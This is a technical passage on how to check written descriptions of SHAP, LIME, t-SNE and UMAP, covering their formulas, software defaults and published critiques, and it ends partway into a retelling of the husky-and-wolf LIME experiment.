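In the notation of Lundberg and Lee, f is the model to be explained and g is the explanation:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent

Only g is linear, while f can be any function. For the alarm that needs one sensor, g = ½z₁ + ½z₂. This matches the alarm when both sensors are present or both are absent, but with one sensor present, g gives 1/2 and the alarm gives 1. So the explanation adds up exactly to the prediction it explains, but it may be a poor guide to what the model does with other inputs.

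*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) prints this formula and then states that "g is the model to be explained". A reader who believed this would conclude that SHAP works only for models that simply add up their features, and might rule it out for a neural network. The paper also credits a word's influence to "the SHAP model", although the model was a text classifier.

The same source contrasts LIME, which fits a linear regression, with SHAP, which uses Shapley values. This is misleading, because Kernel SHAP (the procedure behind KernelExplainer) fits a linear regression as well. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the regression return the Shapley values. A sample with s of the n features present gets the weight

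(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n

For the alarm, both one-sensor samples get the same weight. The two scores have to sum to 1, so we can write them as a and 1 − a. The regression then minimizes (1 − a)² + a², which gives a = 1/2, as before.

The idea that SHAP assumes a linear model may also come from a hasty reading of the original paper, which lists feature independence and model linearity as "optional assumptions" that make v easier to calculate. With both assumptions, a program can run the model once with the missing features set to their averages, instead of averaging many predictions.

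A reader who thinks the model is linear is also likely to treat the scores as slopes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so x scores +2. The prediction peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, but a person with x = 1 who wants a higher result might take the positive score as advice to raise x.

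### More than one SHAP value

A feature's SHAP score depends on how the software fills in missing features, though people speak of "the SHAP value" as if there were only one. In the example from Janzing and colleagues discussed earlier, the model uses only the first of two identical inputs, so f = x₁. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both show the result of one fair coin flip, which came up 1.

| Features included | Missing values filled in independently | Missing values conditioned on the known ones |
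|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **1/4** |

The columns differ only in the third row. If a program fills in x₁ without regard to x₂, the expected prediction stays at 1/2. If it instead uses the fact that x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, the expected prediction rises to 1 and the unused input gets half the credit.

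The right-hand column follows the definition Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, and the left-hand column follows their approximation. Kumar and colleagues call the left-hand version "interventional" because it amounts to changing some inputs while leaving the rest alone.

The SHAP package mostly uses the interventional approach. KernelExplainer replaces missing values with values from a background dataset that the user supplies. For TreeExplainer, the package's tool for models built from decision trees, the default setting since version 0.47 has depended on whether the user supplies background data. If they do, TreeExplainer uses the interventional approach. Otherwise, it follows each tree and, at a split on a missing feature, takes both branches, weighted by the number of training examples that went down each one. Two analysts who both report that they "used SHAP with default settings"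 may therefore have computed different scores.

Kumar and colleagues classify the approach without background data as conditional, but point out that it always gives a score of 0 to a feature the trees never use. For a tree that splits only on x₁, it gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and the other feature 0. The published definition gives each feature 1/4, so neither KernelExplainer nor TreeExplainer matches it here. A checker therefore can't rely on the label "conditional" to predict the scores.

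The choice of background data affects the scores even when the features are independent. In the alarm example, a missing sensor counted as 0. If the background data instead contain every combination of the two sensors equally often, the alarm sounds in three cases out of four, so the base value is 3/4 and each sensor scores only 1/8. The SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference row or a short summary of the data for large problems. With a single row, the scores explain why a prediction differs from the prediction for that row, rather than from the average prediction.

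A description can also get the units wrong. By default, TreeExplainer explains a model's raw output. For a two-class model from XGBoost, a package for building tree models, this output is the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other). For a scikit-learn random forest, it is a probability. A score of +1 in log-odds can raise a prediction from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. "A score of 0.3 means 30 percentage points" would therefore be right for the random forest but wrong for the XGBoost model.

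Since version 0.47, SHAP's KernelExplainer has by default selected ten features to score. A score of zero for any other feature may result from this setting rather than from the model not using the feature.

### How LIME gets its scores

LIME doesn't divide a prediction as SHAP does. Ribeiro and colleagues arrive at their linear formula in four steps:

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Code each part as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
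2. Make many altered copies of the input by keeping random subsets of its parts, and record the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Choose at most K parts, and fit a linear formula to the predictions so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.

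In symbols, step 4 minimizes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π is the weight from step 3, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then fit the final weights by least squares.

The released software differs from this in several details. According to LIME's documentation, the software adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits a ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. For images, it measures distance by the angle between two lists of numbers, which the paper suggests for text. The claim that "LIME uses Lasso" is therefore wrong about most people's LIME output, though it is correct about the paper.

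The documentation also contains a plainer mistake in its entry for the image tool, which describes LIME altering numerical features by drawing from a normal distribution. LIME treats tables that way, but the image tool switches off patches of the picture. The mistaken sentences match the table tool's entry word for word, so someone probably copied them.

### Whether LIME samples near the instance

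People usually summarize LIME in one line as sampling points near the instance and fitting a line to them. The documentation for Captum's *Lime*, a separate implementation, refers to "sampling points around a specified input example". *midr* (2025), which presents a rival method, describes LIME as using predictions "in the vicinity of a specific observation".

Ribeiro and colleagues explain that their samples lie both close to the input and far away, and that the weights capture what is local, although they also write that they sample "around" the input. For text, they choose the number of words to keep uniformly at random, so a copy with two words left is about as likely as a copy with two words missing. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a teaching chapter, correctly says that weights fit the model to the neighbourhood.

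The default code for tables departs further from the usual account. A copy of that code on Hugging Face, with the same defaults as the official documentation, divides each numerical feature into quartiles, four brackets that each hold a quarter of the training data. For each of 5,000 samples, it draws a bracket for every feature separately, weighted by how common each bracket is in the training data, and then picks a value from that bracket. These draws don't depend on the instance being explained. With ten numerical features, a sample has about one chance in a million of landing in the instance's bracket on all ten.

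That leaves the weights to make the explanation local, and by default they do so only weakly. The code records a 1 for each feature that falls in the instance's bracket and a 0 for each that doesn't. If m of the p features don't match, the weight works out as

exp(−m / (1.125 · p))

A sample's weight falls from 1 when it matches on every feature to only 0.41 when it matches on none. The formula in the paper would give a sample with no matches a weight of 0.17 at the same width, but the code takes a square root that isn't in the paper. A typical sample fails to match on three quarters of the features and has a weight of 0.51.

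The software's sample_around_instance option takes effect only when the user has turned off the division into brackets. A programmer who turns on only this option will get the same kind of samples as before and, going by its name, may well wrongly report that the samples were local.

This could change a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to anyone with an income below $30,000, and an applicant earns $29,000. If the applicant's bracket runs from $25,000 to $40,000, LIME compares incomes inside this bracket with incomes outside it, so it cannot show that another $1,000 would reverse the refusal. An adviser who believed that LIME samples near the applicant would expect it to show this.

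*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, with enough samples, the scores from LIME's default method approach values given by an explicit formula in the settings and the model's average behaviour. One can therefore calculate what the scores mean for a given model without relying on the word "local".

LIME's formula may also fail to reproduce the prediction it explains. Suppose we sample the four sensor combinations equally often for the alarm that needs only one sensor, and apply the default weights for two features. Ignoring the slight shrinkage from ridge regression, each sensor scores about 0.39, and the fitted formula gives 1.15 for an alarm whose real output is 1. Lundberg and Lee had this kind of failure in mind when they criticized LIME's weights as heuristic. Their own weights have a drawback that descriptions of SHAP as a "local" method tend to obscure, which is that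 Kernel SHAP doesn't favour samples close to the instance. With four features, for example, it gives a sample that keeps only one of them the same weight as a sample that keeps three.

### Do SHAP scores measure importance?

A description can get all of this right and still call the result a measure of "feature importance", which some researchers regard as the most serious error.

Kumar and colleagues argue that both ways of filling in missing features cause problems. The interventional version gives the model combinations of feature values that cannot occur. If one feature is the product of two others, replacing it alone breaks that relationship and produces an input unlike any the model was trained on. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores make the models look fair.

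The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent coin flips, A and B, both come up 1. When both do, each feature scores 3/8. If the analyst also lists a third feature, C, that is always identical to B, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. A now looks two and a half times as important as B, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues worry about this in discrimination audits where B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless-looking stand-in for it.

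They also object to the axiom that makes Shapley values unique, which requires a feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each game. This suits models that add up their features. But when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, their product is 1, and each feature scores 1/2.

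*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by SHAP's developers, answers part of this by arguing that the choice between the two versions should depend on the application. Kumar and colleagues cite support for both. Adler and colleagues (2018) think an unused feature should get credit if it carries information about a used one, since this can expose redlining, in which a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Merrick and Taly (2019) find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot affect the output. Choosing by application is a good reply to anyone who demands a single correct version, but it doesn't help with the multiplication example, where the features are independent and both versions agree.

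*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues, shows that even with exact scores, a feature irrelevant to a prediction can have a nonzero score and a relevant feature can score zero. Both can happen in the same prediction. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction.

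*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a small example with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They explain the last row. When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Because the features are independent, the choice of SHAP version makes no difference here.

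Létoffé and colleagues blame the function v, not Shapley's formula. They replace the expected prediction with a function that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

A weakness of Létoffé and colleagues' notion of relevance is that, with numerical outputs, someone has to decide how large a change counts. They ignore changes of up to 0.5, but in the same example the change from 1 to 3/2 is exactly 0.5. By their own rule, x₂ = 1 would also guarantee the prediction, so x₂ would be relevant after all. A slightly smaller threshold easily fixes this slip, but a yes-or-no answer about relevance can still depend on the threshold, while SHAP scores respond to the size of every change.

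Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use exact equality for this tree. They also answer a different criticism, that such examples are artificial because they have only a few possible inputs. They construct a continuous model in which the deciding feature again scores 0 and the other scores 1/2. The problem can therefore arise in continuous models, but this example doesn't show how often it arises in models that people actually use.

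Their experiments bear on that question only indirectly. They compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates their corrected scores, on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, as does *The Explanation Game* (2025), which introduced nuSHAP. But the average overlap between the two programs' rankings of features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for the digits, which fits that description, to 0.84 for a well-known dataset of iris flowers, which is far from it. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is wrong, since the two programs measure different things.

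*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) attributes essentially this reply to SHAP's defenders, that scores and relevance may be different measures. The critics respond that they would be mystified if such scores could have a meaning that didn't mislead people. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced a forerunner of SHAP and promised in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0.

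Both sides are partly right, because "no influence" can mean two things. Shapley's axiom guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that never changes the expected prediction, whichever other features are present. In the two-feature example, x₂ does change it when x₁ is unknown, so its score of 1/4 doesn't violate the axiom. In the everyday sense, a feature has no influence if changing it here would leave the output the same, and the example shows that SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero score. SHAP correctly divides the gap between the prediction and the base value, but calling the scores "importance" suggests they show more than that.

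Another defence is that SHAP has proved useful in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who credit it with "significant discoveries in science, engineering, and business" and note that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour and want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that rely on SHAP. Citations are poor evidence that the scores are right. A discovery confirmed by other means is better evidence that SHAP is useful for suggesting ideas, but it doesn't show that the scores ranked the features correctly.

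The critics also overreach when they predict what people will do. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that using these scores in high-risk settings "will inevitably cause human decision makers to assign importance to unimportant features". The mathematics shows that the scores can mislead someone who reads them as importance, but experiments are needed to find out whether people read them that way. Kumar and colleagues cite one relevant study, in which Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

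### Corrected descriptions

A sound description of SHAP scores names the output, the background data and the treatment of missing features. For the holiday flat, it might read:

> The model estimated $140 a night for this flat, $20 more than its average estimate for the 500 flats in the background data. SHAP divides the $20 into +$30 for the number of bedrooms, +$2 for the number of reviews and −$12 for the review score. Each figure is the average change in the expected estimate when that feature's value is added, over all possible orders of adding the features. The software filled in features not yet added with values from the background flats, regardless of the values already added.

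For a classifier, the writer should also state which class the scores are for and whether they are in probabilities or log-odds. A writer who used TreeExplainer without background data should instead state in the last sentence that the software followed both branches at each split on a missing feature, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

LIME has no background data in SHAP's sense, but its default table software draws on the training data in a similar way:

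LIME fitted a linear formula to the model's price estimates for 5,000 artificial flats. It drew each feature's value separately, according to how common the values are in the training data, and gave more weight to artificial flats that matched this flat's quartile on more features. A feature counts as missing when its value falls in a different quartile from this flat's. LIME's −$10 for the review score means that, in the fitted formula, a review score in this flat's quartile lowers the estimate by $10 compared with one in any other quartile.

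For text or images, the description should say that LIME deleted words or blanked out patches. For a classifier, it should name the class being explained, because the software explains class 1 by default, even when the model predicted another. It should also report how well the formula fitted the samples. The software calculates this figure, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing it to users.

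## Checking a description of a two-dimensional map: t-SNE and UMAP

Running t-SNE or UMAP on an image classifier's internal numbers produces a map with one dot per picture. Researchers then describe the groups, gaps, dense patches and stray dots they see. To check the description, a reader needs to know which of these features are also present in the original numbers.

### How t-SNE places the points

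Van der Maaten and Hinton's method has four steps:

1. For each point, turn its distances to the other points into similarities with a bell curve, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ is the width of the curve. The software picks a separate σ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours (a setting called perplexity).
2. Combine the two directions for each pair and scale the results so that they add up to 1. Call the similarity of points i and j pᵢⱼ.
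3. Give each pair of dots on the map a similarity qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is their distance on the map. These also add up to 1.
4. Move the dots until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) puts it, t-SNE minimizes this divergence between a Gaussian distribution for the data and a Student t-distribution for the map:

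mismatch = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), adding over all pairs

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so neighbours in the data have to stay close on the map. A pair with p near zero adds almost nothing, and its dots are affected only by a general push apart that arises because the q's must add up to 1. Before scaling, the similarity between two points is about 0.000004 at five widths apart and about 2 × 10⁻²² at ten. Both are practically zero, so the best map is nearly the same whether two clusters are five widths apart or ten.

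Step 1 removes information about density. Suppose two clusters are identical except that one is ten times as wide, and both are far from everything else. The software picks a σ ten times as large for the wide cluster, so the similarities come out the same, and nothing in them would make one cluster bigger than the other on the map.

### What UMAP's paper promises and what its program does

UMAP starts by finding each point's k nearest neighbours (15 by default). A neighbour at distance d gets the similarity exp(−(d − d₁)/σ), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and all other points get zero. The program sets σ so that each point's similarities add up to log₂(k), then combines the two directions into one similarity μ per pair. On the map, similarity ν falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as distance grows. According to the original paper, UMAP minimizes the cross-entropy between the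 two:

−Σ [μ · log ν + (1 − μ) · log(1 − ν)], adding over all pairs

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes other pairs apart with a weight of 1 − μ, which is 1 for nearly every pair because most points aren't neighbours. The sum would be smallest if the map reproduced the similarities exactly, with ν equal to μ for every pair.

Calculating the push for every pair would be slow, since 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs. The program therefore takes a shortcut. Each time it pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points (five by default). Damrich and Hamprecht calculated that this changes the average weight of the push from 1 − μ to

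w = (dᵢ + dⱼ) · m / 2n

where dᵢ is point i's total similarity to its neighbours, m is the number of random points and n is the size of the dataset. In data on gene activity in the cells of a roundworm, the published weight averaged 0.9999, and the actual weight was never more than 0.0043.

With such a weak push, the best value of ν for a pair is μ/(μ + w) rather than μ. The table gives this value for k = 3 and 10,000 points, calculated without the step that combines the two directions.

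| Neighbour | Distance in a tight cluster | Distance in a loose cluster | Similarity μ in both | Target in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.998 |
| Third | 3 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.995 |

The tight and loose clusters get the same similarities, so UMAP loses information about density much as t-SNE does. The last column shows that UMAP is also designed to place all three neighbours almost equally close, so it keeps little more than a list of which points are neighbours.

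Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the roundworm similarities, so that a cell's most distant neighbour counted for more than its nearest. The map looked much the same, if anything a little more compact. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP still squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. In the roundworm map, a group of cells that spreads in two directions under a simpler method also shrank nearly to a line, which a biologist could easily mistake for a path of development.

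Even Damrich and Hamprecht's formula simplifies the UMAP program slightly. The program's average steps don't, in general, minimize any single quantity, so Damrich and Hamprecht changed the program to push the randomly chosen points away as well. They found that this made no qualitative difference to the maps. They also derived a somewhat different formula for Parametric UMAP, a version that trains a neural network to place the points.

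Specialists still repeat the published description of UMAP. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) says that UMAP minimizes the cross-entropy between the neighbour graphs of the original data and the map. This is correct for the method as proposed, but probably not for most of the maps reviewed in the paper. The paper also says that both methods treat similarity as binary. That is close to what UMAP's code does, but t-SNE uses graded similarities.

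### What a reader can take from the map

t-SNE and UMAP preserve neighbours better than they preserve anything else about the data, though not perfectly. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compares the two methods on trustworthiness (whether neighbours on the map are neighbours in the data) and continuity (whether neighbours in the data stay neighbours on the map). t-SNE scored better than UMAP on both measures in many settings, but small changes to the data affected both methods.

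Some points also have two sets of neighbours, but the map can only put each point in one place. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten 8 whose neighbours were mostly other 8s but included three 1s. A standard UMAP map would put it in one neighbourhood and hide its link to the other. The program was comparing pixels, so it matched the 8 with 1s that don't look much like it to a person. "Similar" in a description of a map means similar by the distance measure that the analyst chose.

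Descriptions of clusters are harder to check. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) accepts that t-SNE reliably shows strong clusters that exist in the data, but proves that you can't always infer the strength of the clustering from the map. In one example, the map shows two clear groups although the points are almost equally far from one another in the data. In another, a single badly placed point makes two obvious clusters appear as a shapeless blob. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, also found real datasets in which t-SNE hid clusters. Better settings didn't help, because a map with a lower mismatch could show the clusters less well.

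UMAP can also split data that has no groups. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) drew 100 random points from a single cloud, and UMAP separated them into groups.

Rerunning UMAP to check a map can fail to expose false patterns. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets, all with default settings. On one dataset, the number of visible groups changed from run to run. On pure noise from a three-dimensional bell curve, the maps showed meaningless dense and sparse patches but hardly changed between runs, so an analyst who reran UMAP could wrongly conclude that the patches were real. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run and taking each point's median position across runs reduced this problem.

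### How often researchers ask the wrong question of a map

Jeon and colleagues looked for misuse of these maps in visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for analysing data. They found 312 papers that used such maps, published since 2008 in the field's main journals and conferences. They kept 136 after removing papers outside their scope, such as those that proposed new mapping methods. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31.

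They sorted what the papers did with their maps into seven tasks and used earlier experiments to decide which methods suit each. The alternatives to t-SNE and UMAP were principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the data along the directions in which it varies most, and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points so that distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible.

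| Task | Question the analyst asks | Better suited |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these points? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, MDS |
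| Cluster distance | How different are these groups? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density | How varied is this group? | PCA, MDS |

For the second row, Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* includes a proof that a t-SNE map can never show one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. So a t-SNE map may help someone notice an outlier, but they can't use it to judge how extreme the outlier is.

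Two coders first classified the papers' methods, tasks and reasons independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable but leaves a fair amount of disagreement, which they settled in three rounds of discussion. The kappa doesn't measure whether the table of suitable methods is right.

Papers usually chose a suitable method for the first three tasks, but much less often for the other four. Jeon and colleagues show the shares of misuse in charts and give no overall percentage in their text. They write that around 50% of PCA and MDS uses were misuses and that UMAP had the highest misuse rate of the four methods, so UMAP's rate was presumably at least half. They count a use as misuse if the method doesn't suit the task, without checking whether the paper's conclusion was wrong. They also ignore the methods' settings,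 because almost none of the papers reported them.

Of the 136 papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Others claimed the method was faithful to the data, including some that used it for a task it doesn't suit. Researchers often cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure, so part of this error began with that paper. One paper called t-SNE stable because its optimization is non-convex, but non-convexity is, if anything, a reason to expect different runs to give different maps.

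### Why they do it

Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use these maps, six from visual analytics and six from other fields. Four knew only of t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Five struggled to choose a final map because the result depended so heavily on the settings. Some thought that t-SNE and UMAP were "immune to criticism", and three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything else. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, four of them without understanding what the settings did.

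Jeon and colleagues also asked eight specialists why published warnings hadn't worked. A widely read guide to t-SNE came out in 2016 and one to UMAP in 2019, but the pattern of misuse looked similar when Jeon and colleagues left out papers from before those years. All eight specialists agreed that misuse persists, which isn't surprising, since they were recruited from researchers who had published on the problem. Five blamed the well-maintained software libraries for t-SNE and UMAP, since other methods are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people like neat clusters.

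Jeon and colleagues conclude that the main cause is poor understanding among reviewers as well as authors. The evidence about authors is mixed.

Some of the people interviewed clearly didn't understand the methods. But a researcher who picks UMAP to avoid a reviewer's objection, or adjusts the settings until the clusters look tidy, may understand the map well enough and still have a motive to misuse it. To separate ignorance from motive as causes of misuse, someone would have to check whether researchers who can state the limits of these maps misuse them less. Jeon and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and they partly assume the answer by treating misuse itself as a sign of ignorance.

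The evidence about reviewers is weaker still. Jeon and colleagues didn't study any reviews. They saw that papers with misused maps were published, considered what authors expected reviewers to do, and inferred that reviewers lacked the knowledge to object. But a reviewer might know UMAP's limits and decide that the map was a side issue. Elsewhere, Jeon and colleagues blame reviewers' lack of interest instead.

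The finding that misuse continued after the warnings doesn't show how much misuse there would have been without them, or whether the authors had read the warnings. How far corrections generally reach later papers is a question for citation studies.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) wrote that the interviews "clearly" confirm practitioners' limited understanding. The 2026 version, under the same title, changes this to "may have a limited understanding", which suits 12 interviews better. The 2026 abstract still states that misuse "stems primarily from limited DR literacy" (DR is dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes t-SNE and UMAP), so anyone who cites the abstract will pass on the stronger claim.

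### Four other fields

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) looked outside computer science, analysing citations in 21,249 papers and closely reading 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was by far the most common method in those 71 papers, and the most frequent task was comparing several clusters, which 65% of them did. That 65% isn't a rate of misuse, because PCA suits comparisons of distance fairly well.

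Cashman and colleagues say inappropriate use is common, but they give types and examples rather than counts. Some researchers interpreted distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances. Others used PCA to find clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP do better, or ran statistical tests on the reduced data. Misusing both kinds of method is consistent with poor understanding, but also with a habit of using whatever is standard in one's field. Cashman and colleagues noticed that scientists were more likely to use complicated methods where an established software package existed, which supports the specialists who blamed software libraries.

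Jeon and colleagues suggest that misuse may be more common outside visual analytics, where people presumably know less about these methods. But PCA is popular in physics, chemistry and business, which suggests that misuse of t-SNE and UMAP in particular may be less common there. The two studies also share an author, Hyeon Jeon, so they aren't fully independent.

Despite that overlap, the 2025 version of Jeon and colleagues' paper wrongly cites Cashman and colleagues for the claim that bioinformatics and chemistry predominantly use t-SNE and UMAP. Cashman and colleagues report that PCA is popular in chemistry, and 18 of the 20 chemistry papers they read used it. The 2026 version of Jeon and colleagues' paper omits the sentence with the error.

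### The genome figure

All of Us, a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, published a UMAP map of its participants' genetic data in a leading journal. The colours showed self-reported race, and the groups on the map appeared to match the colours. Critics objected that the figure gave the false impression that race is biologically determined.

Irizarry couldn't practically get the project's data, so he used a similar public dataset. He included African Americans and Puerto Ricans, who both have West African and European ancestry, along with people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP put the two American populations in distinct clusters, with some people from each in the other's cluster. PCA spread them between the European and West African groups, with African Americans closer to West Africa on average and no clear gap between the two populations.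 Someone who saw only the UMAP map could have inferred a natural boundary where the data show a gradual mixture.

Irizarry used other data, so he showed that UMAP can create such gaps, but not that it created the ones in the published figure. He calls the published map's shapes and separations "likely artifacts of the algorithm". *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* omits "likely" and states that the clusters are an artifact.

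The case shows that a misleading map can get through review at a leading journal, but it doesn't show why. The authors and reviewers may have misunderstood UMAP, or they may have understood it and not foreseen how readers would interpret the figure.

### The case for exploring with these maps

Despite his title, Irizarry calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data, but he objects to presenting its maps as results. When he ran it on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, it produced ten clusters that largely matched the ten digits, a separation that is hard or impossible to get in two dimensions with linear methods such as PCA. A biologist with thousands of unlabelled cells could use such a map to decide which groups to examine first.

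Cashman and colleagues found that some researchers used a map to form a hypothesis and then tested it by other means. More often, researchers took a visible gap between known groups on the map as proof that the measurements could tell the groups apart. A classifier trained on all the original measurements would test that more directly.

Analysts can also skip the map for some questions. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) proposes looking for groups and central points directly in the neighbour graph that UMAP builds before it places any dots. This avoids the distortions of the layout, although the graph still depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours.

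### A corrected description

Some current papers describe their maps carefully. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) maps the second-to-last layer of an astronomy classifier. It names the layer and the distance measure, and notes that UMAP may not preserve global distances. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) warns that UMAP can produce false structures "when mishandled". The warning is useful, but "when mishandled" is too generous, since UMAP also produced false patches from noise with its default settings.

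For a map of an image classifier's internal numbers, a sound description might read:

> Each dot is one of 10,000 test photographs, positioned using the 512 numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer. UMAP (standard software, 15 neighbours, minimum distance 0.1, Euclidean distance) tends to place two photographs close together if either is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The axes, the gaps between groups, and the size and density of groups have no reliable meaning. Lorries formed a separate group in all 20 maps we made after adding 1% noise to the data. In the original 512 numbers, 96% of the lorries' nearest neighbours were also lorries.

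For t-SNE, the writer should give the perplexity instead of the number of neighbours and the minimum distance. A claim that the classifier treats lorries as more like buses than like cars should be based on distances between the groups in the original 512 numbers. To find out whether the classifier relies on the lorry group, someone would have to change those numbers and see whether its answers change.

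## Checking a retold experiment: the husky and wolf classifier

Articles about LIME often retell the husky and wolf demonstration as a story in which the classifier's builders thought it worked until LIME showed that it relied on snow. This story is easier to check than a description of a method, because the experiment happened once and Ribeiro and colleagues published an account of it.

A checker should read that account first and write down the facts that a retelling could change. Five are enough here: whether the flaw was deliberate, what kind of model it was, how many images there were, which animal was pictured in snow, and who noticed the problem. The checker then marks each fact in a retelling as right, wrong or missing. Missing facts are marked separately from wrong ones because most omissions do no harm.

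### The original experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether people could spot a classifier that had learned an accident of data collection so, in their words, they trained "this bad classifier intentionally". They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image network pre-trained by Google, and took the numbers from its first max-pooling layer. They then used these numbers to train a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

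They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. After seeing the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, they answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

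| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

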